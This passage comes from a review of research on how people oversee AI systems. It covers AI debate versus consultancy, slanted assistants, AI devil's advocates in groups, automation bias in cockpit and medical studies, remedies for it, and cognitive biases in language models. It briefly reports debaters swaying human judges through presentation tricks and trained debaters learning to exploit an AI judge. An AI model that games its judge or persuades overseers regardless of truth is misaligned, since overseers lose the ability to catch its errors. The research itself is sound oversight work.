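Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a different pattern on the factual questions. Conversations that led to a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6 for those that led to a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On reading-comprehension questions, conversation length made no significant difference.

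They propose that people may have used a simple strategy on the factual questions, giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right on 60% of questions, whether or not the person knows them. Together they get 20% + 80% × 60% = 68% right, which is better than either alone, without the person detecting any errors. If the model improves to 95%, the total is 96% and the person adds only one percentage point.

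The reanalysis cannot confirm that people used this strategy, since harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But it shows that complementarity does not prove that people checked well.

### COVID-19 claims and strong prior beliefs

Debate did better when Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested it on a divisive subject, COVID-19, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

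In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds, using reference sources, and the judge could question both. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers assigned at random, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Judges gave an answer before and after each debate or consultancy. The table shows the percentage who were right.

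| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. For mainstream judges, the paper reports a 15.2-point benefit, which is the final gap between debate and consultancy (71.1% versus 55.9%). About half of that gap arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Among sceptics, the final gap of 4.7 points was not significant. The analysis also did not clearly show that the gap differed between the two groups.

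Mainstream judges did better with debate than with consultancy because they were less likely to abandon a right answer. The published figures imply that judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under both methods. But they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates, where an opponent could reply to false arguments.

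In the consultancy sessions, when the consultant argued against the judge's first answer, it persuaded the judge 75% of the time if it was right (*r*) and 51% of the time if it was wrong (*w*). Accuracy still fell from 62.8% (*c*) to 58.7%, because *r* was only 1.5 times as large as *w* and, at that value of *c*, would have had to be 1.7 times as large to prevent a drop.

Judges were overconfident under both methods, but less so after debate (a Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy). The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they provide less evidence than 896 separate judges would.

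### Two studies from October 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had each participant judge only one case, so that earlier debates could not influence later judgments. The cases covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, will probably also misjudge a claim about how the US government regulated them.

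People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The study had 507 participants, but these percentages imply only 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group also started below 50%, and people who were guessing would tend to score closer to 50% if they guessed again. The group's final score, 53 right out of 92, is not clearly better than chance. The improvement is encouraging, but its size is uncertain.

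Judges who were more confident after the debate were more often right. In a larger pool of judges who had read a debate on their question, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the case after reading the debate did not improve accuracy.

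The other October study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), tested whether presentation could sway verdicts. Each of its 369 participants judged one debate about a detective story with a known solution. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, both using evidence from the story. In most debates, the researchers changed how one side argued to exploit a bias in human judgment, and they did this equally often for the true and false sides.

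The alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of the people who judged an altered debate could say afterwards which side the researchers had altered. They were less likely than the others to have chosen that side (48% versus 63%), which suggests that noticing the alteration gives some protection.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of the alterations, but it is weaker evidence because the study used only four stories and fixed the speaking order within each. The two stories in which the true side spoke first may just have been easier.

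The 8.6-point shift may also overstate the effect of an average alteration, because the researchers kept only altered debates that had shifted at least one AI judge towards the altered side. Since nobody gave a verdict before the debate, the study can't show whether debate made people more or less accurate.

The two October studies are therefore compatible, because people can learn from a debate and still favour the better performer. Carro and colleagues tested whether people's answers improved after a debate, and Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater could gain votes for reasons unrelated to the truth. The tasks were too different to subtract one effect from the other, but the 8.6-point shift is about half the size of the 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues found.

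Neither study trained its debaters to win. Training could make the problem worse, because it would reward whatever persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which debate training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI model that judged them.

### What could explain the different results

Debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, as Carro and colleagues suggest. Rahman and colleagues' debaters could use reference sources. In earlier experiments, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the debaters lacked that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The GPT-3.5 model in Recchia and colleagues' Study 1 had no sources, and on the questions it got wrong, it may have argued poorly for the right answer.

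Rebuttals could matter too. In Study 1, people saw one argument for each answer, with no rebuttals. A judge who knows no contract law may find both arguments convincing and have no way to choose between them. In the studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, debaters could attack each other's claims.

A less combative exchange might help judges even more. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI systems work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed. Judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. But the judges were AI models, and Carro and colleagues found that people and AI models can respond differently to the same kind of debate.

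The studies also differ in whether judges know which answer the AI system would give on its own. In Study 1, people could ask the model and then defer to it. In the COVID-19 debates, one copy of the model argued for each answer, so judges had no single AI answer to follow. Recchia and colleagues warn that real overseers will often know or guess what the system they are checking has concluded. For example, a radiologist who has already seen an AI tool's reading enters a debate about it with a preference.

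The most important difference may be the comparison that researchers choose. In the COVID-19 study, the consultant was wrong about half the time, which is much worse than an assistant anyone would use. The published figures imply that judges' final accuracy was 83.9% when the consultant was right and 37.4% when it was wrong. If it had been right 75% of the time, like the models in Recchia and colleagues' studies, and judges had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been

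75% × 83.9% + 25% × 37.4% = 72.3%

This is slightly higher than the 70.1% that judges reached after debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method of this kind had beaten a modern AI model that argued to human judges for its own best answer. Carro and colleagues did not make that comparison with human judges either.

Debate could still be the better choice for an overseer whose main job is to catch the AI system's mistakes. On the quarter of cases where the consultant was wrong, the consultant's judges would be right only 37% of the time. If debate kept its 70% accuracy on those cases, it would be the better choice as long as errors there did at least 1.3 times as much harm as other errors. Assuming 70% is optimistic, because a system that gets a question wrong will probably also argue badly for the right answer.

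### Assistants with a political slant

An assistant can supply an opposing view without a formal debate. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o with different political leanings. People who used a slanted assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias in their evaluations than those who used a neutral one. The benefit was larger when the assistant's views opposed the user's.

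The researchers had suspected that a neutral assistant encourages automation bias because it gives people little reason to think for themselves. The greater engagement fits that explanation. It also fits the results from COVID-19 debates, where opposition protected judges from false arguments, although in this study the opposition came from the user.

But people trusted the slanted assistants less. They underestimated how much the slanted assistants helped them and overestimated how much the neutral ones did. An organisation that chose an assistant based on its overseers' preferences could therefore pick the less useful one. When people used two assistants with slants on either side of their own views, their impression of the help matched their performance better.

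### Devil's advocates in groups

Groups make many high-stakes decisions, and a junior member may keep quiet rather than contradict senior colleagues. A human devil's advocate can seem insincere and may become unpopular, whereas software has no standing in the group to lose.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI devil's advocate with 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose pay the seniors could influence. The groups discussed business decisions, such as whom to promote, with and without a chatbot that questioned the emerging consensus about every eight messages. With the chatbot, satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale and satisfaction with the process also rose, but juniors did not feel significantly safer speaking up.

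A devil's advocate is meant to prevent mistakes, so satisfaction is a weak measure of how well it works. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbot improved decisions. The trials of slanted assistants suggest that people may not know which kind of AI help improves their judgment.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment by much of the same team, with 96 participants. It added a way for the junior to send objections privately to the chatbot, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Counterarguments that the chatbot wrote itself improved satisfaction without making juniors feel less safe.

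The best evidence on accuracy comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision with one correct answer. Each member had some information the others lacked, and each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the members had to pool what they knew. In some groups, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when the group agreed too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the facilitator and 32.6% of groups without it.

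The facilitator did not know which candidate was right, so the groups could not have improved by copying its answer. This differs from most of the large effects of AI advice. Part of the gain may reflect greater agreement, since a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. The experiment also cannot show how much playing devil's advocate contributed, because the facilitator also summarised the discussion and drew out quiet members.

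## Automation bias and how large it is

The facilitator in the hiring experiment had no answer for the groups to copy. Most assistants do give an answer, which creates the risk of automation bias. Psychologists were studying this bias in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and they tried several of the remedies that researchers now test with AI.

### The cockpit experiments

Aviation Today (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded the pilots of five indicators besides the warning system that could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the system falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. The magazine suggests that self-doubt may explain this better than blind faith, because a pilot who has not been watching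 closely may assume that the computer detected something they missed.

In a 1998 study using simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots also tended to "remember" warning signs they would have expected to see but that were not there. An overseer saying they checked the evidence is therefore weak proof that they did.

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, and the other half worked unaided for comparison. The aided students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

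The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the gauges or map on the same screen showed they were wrong.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses across all 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, it raised the average from 71.9 to 83.0. In the break-even formula, the aid added 12.7 points of accuracy when it was right (*g*) and removed about 52 points when it was wrong (*h*). It therefore had to be right about 80% of the time to help, and it was right 88% of the time.

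### Why people stop checking

Researchers had treated automation bias separately from complacency, which is monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed both and explained them mainly through attention. When people have several things to do at once, their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one, so they check the machine's work less often and are less likely to notice when it has gone wrong.

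Checking also takes effort and rarely finds a mistake. Suppose a scan-reading tool is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes 30 seconds. A radiologist who checks every scan spends an average of 50 minutes to find one mistake, so skipping any particular check seems reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

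Each piece of correct advice makes the next check seem less necessary. Bengio and colleagues report that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. Someone who has stopped checking will also miss the mistakes that would have made them more careful. But people can follow wrong advice without trusting the aid highly. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

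The evidence on workload is less consistent. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), some studies found that time pressure makes people rely more on automation and others found that it makes them rely less. Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify.

People may also feel that the machine has taken over some of their responsibility. People often try less hard in a group than alone, and Skitka's results suggest something similar happens with an automated aid. The more strongly students agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility", the more errors they made, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. However, students answered after the task, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than why.

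Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a more general willingness to take advice. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing an AI assistant with a human adviser would not remove this part of the problem.

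### Planting wrong advice in medical cases

Researchers can measure how people respond to bad advice by deliberately giving it to them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

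The table shows the percentage of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that looked only at cases its tool got right therefore could not tell which of its radiologists would catch a mistake.

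Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI, tested 44 physicians who should have been better prepared, because all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. In the trial, which ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

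Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted gap in the accuracy of their top diagnosis was 18.3 points.

The average across all six cases understates the effect of the errors, because only three cases contained them. If the 14-point loss came entirely from those three, physicians scored an average of 28 points lower on them. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only those participants, they scored an average of about 40 points lower on the flawed cases.

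### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Neither the mammography experiment nor the Pakistani trial had a group that worked without AI. Both compare the effects of wrong advice with those of right advice, so they can't show whether the assistant did more good than harm.

The inexperienced radiologists, for example, were 59.9 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with correct ones. If the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, this gap is the gain from good advice plus the loss from bad advice (*g* + *h*), but the experiment does not show how much of it is loss. If these radiologists had scored 75% alone, bad advice would have lowered their accuracy by 55 points and good advice would have raised it by only 5, so the AI would have to be right 92% of the time to help. If they had scored 40% alone, bad advice would have lowered their accuracy by 20 points and good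 advice would have raised it by 40, so the AI would only have to be right 34% of the time.

Studies that compare decisions made with and without AI confirm that wrong advice can make decisions worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its level without AI, though correct ones improved it greatly.

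AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool.

The tool had also raised false alarms in 14 cases without cancer, yet readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool, compared with 21% without it. Readers therefore became less likely to report cancer in both sets of cases, so some of the drop in sensitivity may reflect a general reluctance to report it. All the readers had also assessed the cases without the tool first, which makes it harder to separate the tool's effect from the effect of seeing the cases again.

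Eye-tracking gave some evidence that readers searched less carefully. When the tool had missed a cancer, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. This difference is small next to the 32-point loss in sensitivity, so where readers looked may explain less of the loss than how they judged what they saw.

The losses were similar in three quite different experiments. When software failed to flag a problem, the share of problems people missed rose by 29 percentage points in the prescribing experiment described at the start, 32 in the mammography study and 38 in Skitka's flight task. All three included many more machine errors than a good system would make, so they are better evidence of how people respond to an error than of how often errors cause harm.

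### A rate of 7%

Rosbach and colleagues found a much smaller number in a study of pathology, the examination of tissue for disease. They asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but the experts abandoned correct judgments for wrong AI estimates at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%.

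The share of all decisions that wrong AI advice spoils depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how strongly it influences people. In a hypothetical example, an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the overseer alone would get 80% of those right, and the AI's advice overturns half of these correct judgments. The advice then spoils only 4% of all decisions, but it cuts the overseer's accuracy from 80% to 40% on the cases the AI gets wrong. That drop in accuracy should matter more to an overseer whose main job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

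Time pressure did not make the pathology experts accept wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts relied less on the AI when they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgment by 26% in relative terms, for example from 30% to 38%. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and they give no single figure for its size.

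### Training and reminders to verify

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students doing the same flight task. One group heard the usual explanation that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. Another heard that they had to check every instruction. A third also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them.

Only the third kind of training significantly reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Students who received it followed 2.59 of the six on average, compared with 3.31 for those told that they had to check and 3.84 for those told that they could. The training had no effect on omissions. People can examine a wrong instruction, but nothing on the screen draws their attention to an event the aid has failed to announce. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction reduced neither kind of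 error.

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training. Because all of them had taken the course, the study cannot show whether the training reduced the bias.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 trial mentioned earlier, was run by the same team and tested a nudge given to physicians during the task. Half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. Physicians who received the nudge were told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each case, they also saw its recommendation rated with a number and a coloured traffic light, based on the average rating from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who did not receive the nudge (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

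This is one of the more promising results, but the traffic light can give physicians a second opinion on which recommendations to distrust, as well as a reminder to be careful. It will work less well when the other models make the same mistake as the first, and the researchers' planted errors may have been easier for those models to spot than errors that AI systems make on their own. The published average also does not show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more good advice.

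### Explanations

An explanation could help people find a mistake by giving them reasoning to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked alone, and the others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

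| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct from those in which it was not.

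Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (last column). This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Part of the gain in accuracy came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning.

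Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways and got different results. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage over the other formats when they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant effect when they included only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The second test left out cases where the format could have made the most difference. The study is good evidence that this kind of output can make radiologists more accurate, but only weak evidence that it makes them better at catching mistakes.

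Showing people alternatives may not work like asking them to consider the opposite. GPT-4's list of five diagnoses included the correct one in 80% of cases, but radiologists usually still followed its first choice when that choice was wrong. They saw the diagnoses in the AI's ranked order and did not have to argue for any of the alternatives.

### Accountability and a second person

It is unclear whether holding people accountable for their decisions makes them check automation more. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, whatever they had been told. However, the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

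Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's experiment either. In half of the sessions, a pilot and a co-pilot were both responsible for monitoring the same events, and these pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties. A second reviewer who could concentrate on checking might do better. But requiring a second doctor to sign each AI-assisted report would probably help little if that doctor had no time to look at the scan.

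Bengio and colleagues mention another proposal, "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. A hospital could insert known errors into a tool's output, under safe conditions, and count how many its radiologists catch. This would at least measure overreliance among the hospital's own staff, which experiments on students and volunteers cannot do.

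### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer. The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), compared three such designs with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they asked.

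Together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't. If an organisation lets its overseers choose their own software, they may therefore lose this protection, especially those who need it most.

Bad advice can still mislead people who decide first. The judges in the COVID-19 experiment and the freelancers who researched law and surgery questions all gave their own answers first, and some of them still became more convinced of an AI's wrong answer. People who answer first can compare the advice with their own answer, but they still have to work out which is right.

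Cognitive forcing can also lead people to reject good advice, because they may defend a first answer that was wrong. A fair test therefore has to count how much good advice people reject as well as how much bad advice they accept.

### Ignoring good advice

Research on human advisers suggests that people often give advice too little weight. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's:

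weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, they have moved halfway towards the advice and so given it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although moving halfway is usually sensible when the advice is independent and well meant. In one study of cancer risk, family doctors gave an AI's advice a weight of about 0.54.

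When the adviser is better than the person, even halfway is too little. Suppose that a doctor's estimates have noise of 4 and an AI's have noise of 2, with no bias and no connection between their errors. If the doctor gives the advice a weight of *w*, the result is

mean squared error = (1 − *w*)² × 16 + *w*² × 4

With a weight of 0.3 on the AI's estimate, the squared error is 8.2. It falls to 5 at a weight of 0.5 and to 3.2 at 0.8, the best weight. Copying the AI's estimate gives an error of 4, which is better than averaging the two estimates equally.

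In the pathology study, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring bias, but an AI's influence is a bias only when people give its advice more weight than its accuracy justifies. By the arithmetic above, the experts could equally have been using the advice reasonably, especially since their performance improved.

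Physicians may also have failed to use good advice in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The trial gave 50 physicians complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and others may have asked poor questions and never seen GPT-4's best answer. The trial did not measure which of these happened.

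Underreliance was clearly the larger problem in the used-car experiment, where people rejected correct verdicts more often than they accepted wrong ones. Making people generally more sceptical of an assistant can therefore worsen their decisions. If Skitka's students had followed their aid half as often, whether it was right or wrong, they would have lost half of its 5-point benefit. General scepticism would have helped only if an error on the events the aid got wrong did at least 1.8 times as much harm as an error on the events it got right. That may well be true in a cockpit, where following a false fire warning means shutting down a working engine.

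## The AI's own biases and how people take them on

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the AI's mistakes. Real AI systems make their own, and some of these mistakes go in the same direction every time. An overseer who follows a systematic mistake gets every case of that kind wrong, not just one, and may keep doing so after they stop using the AI.

### Which biases language models show

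Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven language models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families for six biases, using 12,350 separate requests. Each of 30 management decisions came in two versions, differing only in a detail that should not affect the answer, such as an arbitrary number. The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options.

Kraishan scored the shift between the two versions from −1 to +1. A positive score means the detail moved the model's answer in the direction it usually moves people's answers, and a negative score means it moved the model's answer in the opposite direction. On an 11-option scale, a score of 0.1 is a shift of one option.

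| Bias | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Same direction as people |
| Framing (choosing differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses) | −0.34 | Opposite direction |
| Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) | −0.59 | Opposite in all seven models, but varied widely between questions |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | Opposite in all seven models, but not statistically reliable |
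| Escalation of commitment (continuing with a failing plan, as in the sunk-cost fallacy) | −0.07 | Opposite in all seven models, but not statistically reliable |
| Availability (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) | −0.04 | No clear effect |

Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in humans. Its effect size was *d* = 1.89, but this mostly reflects how consistent the shift was across models and questions, so it can't be compared with the *d* values for training courses. With only five questions per bias, framing was the only bias that reliably ran in the opposite direction from humans.

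A negative score is not always a mistake. Kraishan points out that someone who chose the option with the best average payoff would also get one on the loss-aversion questions. A score near zero doesn't prove good judgment either, since a model can ignore an irrelevant number and still not know the answer. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a similar point in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

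Tests on older models more often found biases in the same direction as people's. For example, *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that anchors usually shifted the estimates of six small models, though by very different amounts. An organisation therefore can't assume that its assistant has the usual human biases, or that a new version has the same biases as the old one.

Reasoning for longer did not reliably help. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored about as far from zero as similar models that did not. However, the test covered only fairly short reasoning. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), but at that limit Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 on average and GPT-5.1 only 118. Much longer reasoning, or a stronger model, might give a different result.

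### Copying a bias from the prompt

A model's bias can also depend on what it has just read. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offered GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 a series of coin-toss bets and measured their loss aversion. A value of 1 means losses and gains count equally, and a value of 2 means losses count twice as much as gains.

GPT-4o's loss aversion value was 1.09 when it had nothing to read. It rose to 1.79 when the model read the abstract of a research review that had found strong loss aversion in people, and to 1.52 with the full review. The model's choices moved towards loss aversion even though the review presented it as a bias. Qwen 2.5's value reached only 1.17 with the same abstract.

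The prompt had told the models to answer using only the information provided, which partly encouraged copying. Another of the experiments omitted that instruction. It described made-up results in which people were either loss averse or drawn to risky bets, and both models' choices shifted to match. The shift was about the same whether the results supposedly came from 10,583 people or from 43.

GPT-4o copied less when it had to answer all the bets together, following the human results only on the bet where doing so cost nothing on average. These are old models, and newer ones may copy less. But the experiments suggest that an assistant that reads a hospital's past reports before giving advice could reproduce a bad habit from them, even if the reports describe the habit as a mistake.

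### Moral decisions

Some oversight decisions are moral as well as factual. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, describes a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who found that language models tend to choose inaction over action in moral dilemmas. People also have this omission bias, preferring harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. The researchers call the models' biases "amplified" in their title.

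If a system keeps running until someone stops it, an assistant biased toward inaction would tend to favour leaving it on. If the system needs approval for each step, the same bias would tend to favour withholding approval. The effect on safety therefore depends on what happens when the overseer does nothing.

Results like these can be fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments could change when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about such judgments do not hold up. A hospital or court would need to test its assistant with several wordings of the same decision before drawing conclusions about its moral leanings.

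### When an opposite bias helps

An assistant whose bias is opposite to the overseer's could cancel it out. If the overseer gives the advice a weight of *w*, the bias of the final estimate is

(1 − *w*) × overseer's bias + *w* × assistant's bias

Suppose a radiologist overestimates the chance of a bleed by 6 percentage points on average, and the assistant underestimates it by 3. If the radiologist gives the assistant's estimate a weight of one third, the radiologist's bias falls to 3 points, and at two thirds it disappears. But a radiologist who copies the assistant underestimates the chance by 3 points. This error is smaller than the original one, but it could do more harm if missed bleeds are worse than needless follow-up scans.

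If the assistant also overestimated by 3 points, no weight between 0 and 1 could reduce the bias below 3. Von Felten (2025) uses the term "compound human-AI bias" in *Beyond Isolation* for the way human and AI biases can strengthen or weaken each other.

When an overseer and an AI assistant have opposite biases, their answers to a yes-or-no question can't be averaged, but their disagreements can still help by giving the overseer a reason to look again. If they share the same bias, they will tend to agree on the same wrong answers, so no disagreement alerts the overseer to a problem.

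An organisation would have to measure two biases on its own cases before relying on them to cancel out. Measurements from elsewhere are not enough, because Kraishan found that the size of the shift varied widely even between questions about the same bias.

### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

Hills tried a simpler remedy, which was to follow a model's answer with the question "Could you be wrong?" This is a version of "consider the opposite" for AI. Hills tried it on GPT-4o in three situations:

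- The model had paired words such as "home" and "children" with the name Sara, and "salary" and "career" with John. After the question, it acknowledged that it had followed gender stereotypes.
- It had answered a medical question about a made-up disease. It then noted that the disease appeared to be fictional.
- It had described the theory that too much choice makes people less satisfied, without mentioning the evidence against it. It then said that some replications had failed.

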